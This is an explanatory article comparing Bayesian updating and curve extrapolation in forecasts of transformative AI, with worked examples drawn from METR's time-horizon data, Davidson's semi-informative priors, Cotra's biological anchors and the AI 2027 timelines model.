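# Bayesian updating and curve fitting in forecasts of transformative AI

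## What are the two ways of putting a date on transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who forecast its arrival mostly work in one of two ways. Some assign probabilities to several hypotheses about how AI progress will go, then use Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Others fit a curve to measurements of something, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, and extend the curve. Their forecast is the date when it crosses a level they think important.

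Many of these forecasts are for a related milestone instead of transformative AI itself. One such milestone is AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Another is an AI that can take over the coding work of AI research. Such a system could exist years before the economy changes much, so a date for one milestone can't be used as a date for another.

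### Bayes' rule

The rule connects three quantities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the handiest form uses odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

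The last fraction, the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster has two hypotheses about some measure of AI ability: under "fast" it doubles every four months, and under "slow" it doubles every seven. She thinks slow is four times as likely, so her prior odds on fast are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Over a year, fast predicts eightfold growth and slow predicts growth of about 3.3 times. Because the measurements are noisy, she estimates that a reading of sixfold growth or more would occur 60% of the time if fast is true and 15% of the time if slow is true. A year later, the reading is above sixfold. The Bayes factor is 60/15 = 4, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, and her probability for fast rises from 20% to 50%.

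Suppose she had thought such a reading 33% likely under fast and 30% likely under slow. The Bayes factor would have been 1.1, and her probability of fast would have risen from 20% to just under 22%. Evidence that is about equally likely under both hypotheses changes the odds very little, even if the growth looks spectacular on a chart.

To get a date, she works out how long each hypothesis implies it will take to reach the level that matters. If that level is ten doublings away, reaching it takes 40 months under the fast hypothesis and 70 under the slow one, and she puts half her probability near each date. With more than two hypotheses, she would still multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the products to add up to 1.

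### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in superexponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off, so each doubling takes longer until the curve can no longer double. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six. In the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the sigmoid row, the ceiling is 64 times the starting value.

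| Growth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Superexponential | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Sigmoid | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.3 | never |

The exponential takes 18 months to double three times, an eightfold rise, while the superexponential takes 16.3 months and the sigmoid 18.6. Someone with a few noisy readings from that period would struggle to tell the curves apart, even though the superexponential is about to accelerate sharply and the sigmoid will reach half its ceiling two doublings later.

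"Superexponential" describes a family of curves, only some of which reach infinity at a finite date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the central case of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time (60 months in the table's example), and the formula gives infinity at the end of that time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Growth is also superexponential if the doublings take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and so on, with the nth doubling taking six months divided by n, but these times add up without limit, so the curve stays finite at every date.

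### METR's time horizon

Most recent curve forecasts start from a data series published by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit used in the series, the 50% time horizon. This is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system succeeds at in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

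METR's current method begins with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's value. AI agents then attempt the tasks, typically six times each, and for each system METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

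$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, α stands for the system's ability, and β for how steeply success falls off with length. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1 it comes to 64 minutes, and the same system would succeed 73% of the time on tasks half as long and 27% of the time on tasks twice as long.

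Those percentages are averages over quite different tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR uses release dates only at this step. It plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and fits a line to the points. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the success curves do not use release dates. The measurement method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially, so their exponential growth is a finding about the data so far.

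In its January release of the current task suite, METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, one of 60 minutes. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to the chart in May, at 16 hours or more. The doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

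### How good the measurements are

Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, which METR obtains by redrawing tasks at random from its suite and fitting the curve again. The interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, roughly a factor of two each way. One of the original work's main authors wrote, in a note for METR on how people misread that work, that Opus 4.5's real horizon could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half.

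The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. Since May 2026 METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite, so Mythos Preview's figure is little more than a lower bound. The longest horizons also depend more on the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

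The slope of the trend matters more to a forecaster than any single point, and it has held up better. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test for one bias, because the public data do not show whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. METR's author reports a related worry from a colleague: if the guessed lengths of the longest tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error would matter because a speed-up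 is what separates superexponential growth from exponential.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. They used the data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

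METR has since updated its measurements with a new test suite. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a time horizon of about one human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. The models did poorly on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff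 found none of the evaluations useful.

There is dispute over how far the horizons carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the systems handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and insiders can be far quicker. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would set a forecast back by five doublings without changing the slope. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would also lower the slope and be a much bigger problem for the forecast.

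### Where the methods part

A forecaster who has the series still has to choose a curve to extend it. METR chose an exponential because, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a superexponential curve with a finite-time singularity). METR rejects a sigmoid because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a sigmoid constrains its ceiling so loosely that small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. These are good reasons for describing the past with an exponential. But the loosely constrained ceiling only means that nobody can work out from the data where growth would stop, which is not evidence that growth will continue.

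A forecaster who assumes exponential growth still has to choose the year in which the fit begins. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 320 minutes, and reaching one working month (167 hours) would take almost exactly five more doublings. METR has published doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, from fits that differ only in their starting year. Counting from the model's release, these give dates of February 2027, September 2027 and July 2028 respectively.

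Letting the doubling time shrink makes the range of dates much wider. The METR author's note discusses the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One parameter in the model sets how quickly successive doublings speed up or slow down. Varying it moves the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding work of AI research, between 2028 and 2050. The author says METR has little data on what its value should be. By comparison, getting the latest horizon wrong by a factor of two on an exponential shifts the date by one doubling, or roughly three to six months. The choice of curve can shift the date by 22 years, and a confidence interval that takes the curve for granted doesn't include that uncertainty.

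A Bayesian forecaster has to write down the hypotheses, how probable each one is, and what each predicts, so a critic can dispute a specific number. A curve forecast depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses, but it often gives only a date and a range around it, so the reader can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the curve is 90% likely to hold or 20%.

The curve gives a date for reaching a time horizon, but the forecaster must also assume which horizon amounts to transformative AI, AGI or an automated coder. This second assumption also tends to go unstated. METR's author thinks it is "fraught" to speculate about what horizons of months or years would bring. For instance, all the tasks in the suite are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with other people. A Bayesian would assign a separate probability to the link between a given horizon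 and transformative AI.

The numbers in a Bayesian forecast can be explicit and still be wrong. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" calculation treats the history of AI research as a run of failed trials, and its result depends on when the trials began, what counts as a trial, and how likely the first one was to succeed. Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, even if none of them is true.

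The two methods are compatible, because a curve can be one of the hypotheses. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model partly works this way. It spreads probability over several guesses at how much computation a transformative system would need, based on comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and then extrapolates trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to find when developers could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main forecasts as they stood in 2022, treated whole models as hypotheses. It asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Cotra's model, with a median date of 2052, received a weight of 0.50; Davidson's, with a median beyond 2100, received 0.28; three others shared the remainder. The weighted average had a median of 2089, though Epoch cautioned that this result was sensitive to the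 weights and even more sensitive to the averaging method. The weights served as priors, but Epoch did not multiply them by how well each model had predicted the evidence so far, as Bayes' rule would require.

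## How does an explicit Bayesian calculation give a probability for each year?

The simplest explicit calculation ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson (2021) takes this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort the field puts in each year and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He counts software as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

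### Counting years without AGI

Each year of research counts as a trial, like one toss of a biased coin. The chance of success, *p*, is the same every year but unknown, so the hypotheses are the possible values of *p*, from 0 to 1. For a given value of *p*, the likelihood of a year without AGI is 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the weight on that value by 1 − *p* after each such year, then rescales all the weights. The multiplication reduces the weight on large values much more than on small ones.

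The forecaster also needs a starting distribution over *p*. Davidson uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fixes its shape with two numbers. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of AGI in the first year of trying. The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to *f*. It is as if she had already seen *v* successes before research began, along with enough failures to make *f* the overall success rate. After *n* failed years, her chance of success in the next one is

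$$\frac{1}{1/f+n/v}$$

With one virtual success, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(1/*f* + *n*), where *f* is the starting probability and *n* is the number of failures so far. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 and sees 64 failures gives the next year a chance of 1/364.

For a longer period she multiplies the chances of failure in each year. Over the next *m* years, with one virtual success, the product is

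$$\frac{1/f+n-1}{1/f+n}\times\frac{1/f+n}{1/f+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{1/f+n+m-2}{1/f+n+m-1}=\frac{1/f+n-1}{1/f+n+m-1}$$

because each denominator except the last cancels the next numerator. Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

$$P=\frac{m}{1/f+n+m-1}$$

Setting *f* to 1/2 makes every value of *p* equally likely at the start. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise a given number of times. For AGI between 2020 and 2036, with *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%. Setting *f* to 1/300 instead gives 16/379, or about 4%.

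If we start again from 2026, *n* is 70 and *m* is 10, and the two probabilities fall to 10/81 (12%) and 10/379 (2.6%). The denominators stay the same because *n* and *m* still add up to 80. Each further year without AGI takes another 1/81 or 1/379 off the probability of AGI by 2036. The table applies the formula to other values of *f*. Its last column gives the year by which the probability of AGI reaches 50%, calculated from 2026.

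| First-trial probability | 2020 to 2036 | 2026 to 2036 | 2026 to 2050 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% | 25.3% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3095 |

The same method gives a probability for each year. With *f* = 1/300, the chance that AGI arrives in the first year from 2026 is 0.27%, and the chance for the tenth year is 0.26%. The distribution is almost flat, so no year or decade stands out.

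Laplace's rule clearly gives too high a probability here. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The chance within ten years rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

Forecasts made decades later suffer much less from this. As the unit shrinks, *n* and *m* grow until the other terms in the denominator no longer matter, and the formula becomes

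$$P=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

where *T* is the time that has passed without success and *t* is the time ahead. For an event that has never happened, this is the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule proposed by Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil. It gives 20% for 2020 to 2036 and 12.5% for 2026 to 2036, whatever the unit. But the only reason for doubt in this version is the record of failure, so a project that began last week has even odds of finishing by next week. People know before they start that ambitious research rarely works that fast, and Davidson brings in that knowledge by choosing a much lower *f*.

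### Where the inputs come from

Davidson sets *f* by asking how often comparable efforts succeed. He thinks the most informative comparison is with ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for having picked successes, he estimates *f* conservatively at 1/300, which means a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of effort, and optimistically at 1/50.

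His other comparisons are weaker. He derives a ceiling of 1/130 from the rarity of technologies that transformed work and society. He gets about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures, which have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also considers other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. He gets a ceiling of 1/100 by supposing that there were ten and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a decade.

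He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. A factor of three alone takes the 2036 figure from 4.2% down to 1.6% or up to 8.9%. (Readers who start from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated guide, should know that it gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15%.)

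The number of virtual successes matters less. If *f* is 1/100, fifty years of failure lower the annual chance to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the update with 0.1 much too large and the update with ten much too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *f* at 1/300, that range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 3.6% and 4.2%.

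The start date also matters less than it might seem. Moving it to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy hardware with the estimated computing power of a human brain, raises the probability from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut it to 0.2%, but Davidson replies that an ancient year brought far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability is around 3%.

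These choices change little because a forecaster with a low *f* already expected failure. Sixty-four years without AGI lower her annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that AI's long record of falling short of AGI cannot by itself justify a figure much below 5% for 2036. Anyone who goes lower within his framework must have thought before 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

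### Counting researchers and computation instead

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the field's cumulative researcher-years. This would give the same answers as counting years if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. His preferred estimate for AI is 11%, which gives about 2.5 times as many trials each year. Multiplying both *n* and *m* by 2.5 gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8.0%, close to his own 7.9%. The probability rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances.

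In his third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert research into computation, he uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. The field's total researcher-years roughly doubled over that period, and a 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The resulting probability for 2036 is 7% if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million by then, and 13% if it reaches $100 billion. Comparisons with biology bring his central figure for this definition to 15%.

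| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Davidson's weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central combined figure, Davidson starts with 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then uses Bayes' rule to update these weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which reduces the weight on definitions that made its arrival by then more likely. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility and the rest on the calendar-year model with *f* = 1/300. That model gives an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, while impossibility gives 100%, so her weight on impossibility rises to 23%. With *f* = 1/20, the model gives a 23% chance of no AGI by 2020, and her weight on impossibility rises to 52%. Davidson thinks that increase is implausibly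 large and considers it a strong reason to keep *f* below 1/20.

His central estimate for 2100 is 20%. He also recalculated the probabilities assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, for readers who thought the AI of 2021 ruled out AGI that soon. This assumption lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The lower estimate now applies, although it still uses his 2021 forecasts of how research and computation would grow.

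### Spreading probability over amounts of computation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates the date differently, starting from weights on different estimates of how much computation a transformative system needs. As Epoch AI explains, this approach assumes that computation for training is the main obstacle, whereas Davidson assumes almost nothing about how AI development works.

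Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, used some of her estimates in a version small enough to do by hand. It measures computation in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The range runs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations. The lower figure is enough to run a program as demanding as a human brain for about two weeks while engineers fix its bugs. The upper figure is Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems that existed during the evolution that led to humans.

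These limits are 20 factors of ten apart. Davidson reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more computation than evolution used and spreads the other 80% evenly, which puts 4% on each factor of ten. By 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had used about 3 × 10²³ operations. That covered roughly 2.7 factors of ten without producing AGI, so he sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest, which raises each remaining factor of ten from 4% to about 4.5%. If developers cover another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 15%, and if they cover 6.3, it is 28%.

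The same step works at any later level. Suppose the largest run reaches 10²⁷ operations and AGI still has not arrived. That rules out six factors of ten, which held 24% of the original probability. The chance for each remaining factor of ten rises to 5.3%, and the chance that AGI needs more than evolution did rises from 20% to 26%. Failure therefore raises the chance of success at the next factor of ten, even though it also suggests that AGI is harder to reach overall. In the calendar-year model, failure can only lower the chance for the next trial.

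This difference comes from the upper limit. A beta distribution has a long tail and works badly with limits. Davidson shows that someone who rules out AGI below 10²⁰ operations, is 90% confident of it by 10⁴⁰, and treats each factor of ten as a trial would have to put more than half the probability below 10²³. An even spread avoids that, but only by assuming that every factor of ten is equally likely.

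Setting the passed levels to zero is also too harsh. It assumes that developers would have built AGI as soon as they had enough computation, but they might have had the hardware and lacked the algorithm. If a large enough run had only a 50% chance of producing AGI promptly, each passed level would keep half its weight, and in the 10²⁷ example the figure for the next new factor of ten would rise to 4.5% instead of 5.3%.

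### How long will the trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies a similar calculation to the trend in AI capabilities. He is answering people who dismiss forecasts of rapid progress because every exponential eventually levels off. He agrees that this one will, but says that we can't predict when from that fact alone. He thinks the best way to find out is to understand what drives the trend. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has.

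The calculation treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of that life already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend has run for *T* years, it will end within another *t* only if that fraction is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the chance of that is

$$1-\frac{T}{T+t}=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

This is the time-invariant Laplace formula again, with the end of the trend in place of the arrival of AGI. Alexander counts seven years, from 2019, when many people date the start of the period in which developers improved AI mainly by making models bigger. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. It reaches 50% after another seven years, which is the median. (The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves so much probability on very long lives, so "on average" has to refer to the median.)

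The result depends heavily on when the trend began. The doubling time of METR's time horizons is less than half as long if the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019. If 2024 marks the start of a new trend, then *T* is two years and the chance of a change within the next two is 50%. The change could also be a speed-up, because the calculation estimates when the present pattern will end but not what will replace it.

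Davidson is suspicious of this kind of reasoning. Nobody who sees a month-old building expects it to stand for just one more month, because people know how long buildings usually last. He prefers to use one virtual success but also finds half of one plausible. Using half would change the chance that the trend ends within two years to 1 − √(7/9), or 12%.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that the forecaster should think of herself as a random observer, instead of treating the present as a random year, and that there are more observers in later years. If the number of observers grows exponentially, the typical one lives just one doubling before the end. In a field growing 11% a year, the end is then less than seven years away for the typical observer, however long ago the field began.

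The two uses of the formula can also contradict each other. Counting from 1956, it gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2036. Counting from 2019, it gives the AI trend a 7/17 chance, or 41%, of lasting until 2036. If ten more years of this trend would produce AGI, then the chance of AGI by 2036 is at least 41% on the second calculation, but 12.5% on the first. The formula doesn't determine whether a forecaster should start from ignorance about AGI or ignorance about the trend.

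### Objections to the trials

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* denies that there is any clear-cut "first trial" or a sensible probability for one, and calls the whole prior "useless". That probability is certainly strange to estimate, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and the true chance for that first year was therefore close to zero.

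Davidson answers part of this objection well. His *f* is shorthand for a claim about a longer period. With one virtual success, a value of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years of effort, and a critic can dispute that claim without picturing a first trial. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He suspects that any reasonable alternative would change his results by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument isn't conclusive.

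The answer works only for a forecaster who claims not to know how much work remains. If she had known in 2020 that three independent achievements were still missing, Laplace's rule would have given each a 20% chance by 2036, and the chance of all three would have been 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Evidence about what AI can already do matters far more here than the choice between one trial and many.

Davidson's choice of reference classes is harder to defend. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson foresaw this problem and uses his ceiling of 1/100 to address it. If ten such projects all started fresh at 1/100, about 0.9 of them would be expected to succeed in the first decade, which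 he thinks is too many. However, he has very little confidence in these exact numbers. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and the long development from Charles Babbage's designs to working computers, but he did not work out what values of *f* those would imply. The range from 1/1000 to 1/100 is his considered judgment, and the precision of the later steps does not make it more accurate.

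### Adding what AI can do

The most serious limitation, which Davidson himself states, is that he leaves out all evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. He acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence, and he calls his result a prior because it excludes it. He says it would be pointless to use his method to forecast the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it.

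His trials capture very little of what has happened since 2020. With *f* = 1/300, six more years without AGI lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370, whether AI made no progress in that time or came very close to AGI. A measure of capability can distinguish between those cases, and it enters the calculation through the likelihood.

The evidence could be the time horizon of about 12 hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For each period in which AGI might arrive, the forecaster estimates how probable such a result would have been by February 2026 if AGI were going to arrive in that period. The priors in this example come from the formula with *f* = 1/300 and *n* = 70, and the likelihoods are invented.

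| AGI arrives | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 2036 to 2056 | 4.9% | 30% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 2056 to 2100 | 9.2% | 10% | 0.9% | 12% |
| After 2100 | 83.3% | 5% | 4.2% | 53% |

A single piece of evidence raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from under 3% to 17%. It changes the forecast far more than 70 years without AGI did, because the forecaster thinks this evidence is ten times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is more than 70 years away.

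The last row affects the result most. If she thought there was only a 2% chance of such a system by 2026 if AGI were still more than 70 years off, her posterior for 2036 would be 25%, and her posterior for after 2100 would fall from 53% to 31%. Two forecasters would therefore gain most from arguing about how surprising today's systems would be if AGI were a long way off. Someone who thinks that doing automatically scored software tasks is a narrow skill, which could improve enormously without bringing AGI closer, will give nearly equal likelihoods in every row, and her posterior will stay close to her prior.

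The forecaster updates in the same way on evidence of weakness, such as the recent models' failure to design useful AI evaluations for METR. If she thinks this failure was 60% likely in a world with AGI by 2036 and 90% likely in a world without it, the Bayes factor is 2/3, and her 17% falls to about 12%. She has to estimate both probabilities given the time-horizon result she has already used. This matters even more for the other points on METR's chart. Once she has counted the 12-hour result, a 5-hour result from a slightly older model adds very little evidence, and treating the two as independent would count much of the same progress twice.

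She also has to set her likelihoods without letting the outcome influence them, which is hard once she knows the outcome. Writing them down before the next measurement would help. She could also derive them from growth curves instead of her own judgment, giving each curve a weight and using it to predict the time horizon for a given date.

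## How does a superexponential curve turn a few measurements into a date?

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario's timing. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The AI doesn't have to decide which experiments to run. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption.

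The simpler of their two models extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the task length they think a superhuman coder must handle. They use the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because the AI has to succeed more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

### The inputs

| Input | Middle value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | none |
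| First doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Shortening rate, if growth is superexponential | 10% | none |
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 working years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 working months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

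The horizons are in working time, so a one-year horizon is 2,000 hours. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between several trends. METR's series had doubled every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024, and the doubling time on a separate coding benchmark was 2.5 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree by a factor of 80 about the horizon needed. Lifland starts from six months of real work. He raises this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects, and the people METR timed were new to the tasks and not always experts. Jurkovic thinks an AI with a horizon of about a month on the same scale could automate large parts of AI research with a little human help.

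Lifland also gives a 45% probability that the curve is exponential, 45% that it is superexponential and 10% that it is subexponential, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic's probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%.

### From shrinking doublings to a formula

Lifland and Jurkovic describe the superexponential case in words and add up the doublings in their code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal turned their rule into an equation for the horizon at any date.

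Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and *a* the shortening rate. The doublings take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − *a*), *T*₀(1 − *a*)² and so on, so the first *n* of them take

$$t=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-at/T_0)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

The horizon has then grown from its starting value *H*₀ to *H*₀ × 2ⁿ, which is

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{a\,t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}$$

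With the middle values, *H*(*t*) is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58), with *t* in months. After 4.5 months the term in brackets is 0.9 and the horizon has doubled to 30 minutes, as it should. The horizon reaches five working years after 36 months, 237 working years after 40 months, and more than nine million working years after 44 months. At 45 months the term in brackets is zero and the formula gives infinity.

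That date is *T*₀/*a*, so it depends only on the length of the first doubling and the shortening rate, not on the starting horizon. After that date the formula breaks down, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. This doesn't necessarily rule the curve out, because an approximation can be good over a limited range, and the simulation stops using the curve once the horizon passes the threshold.

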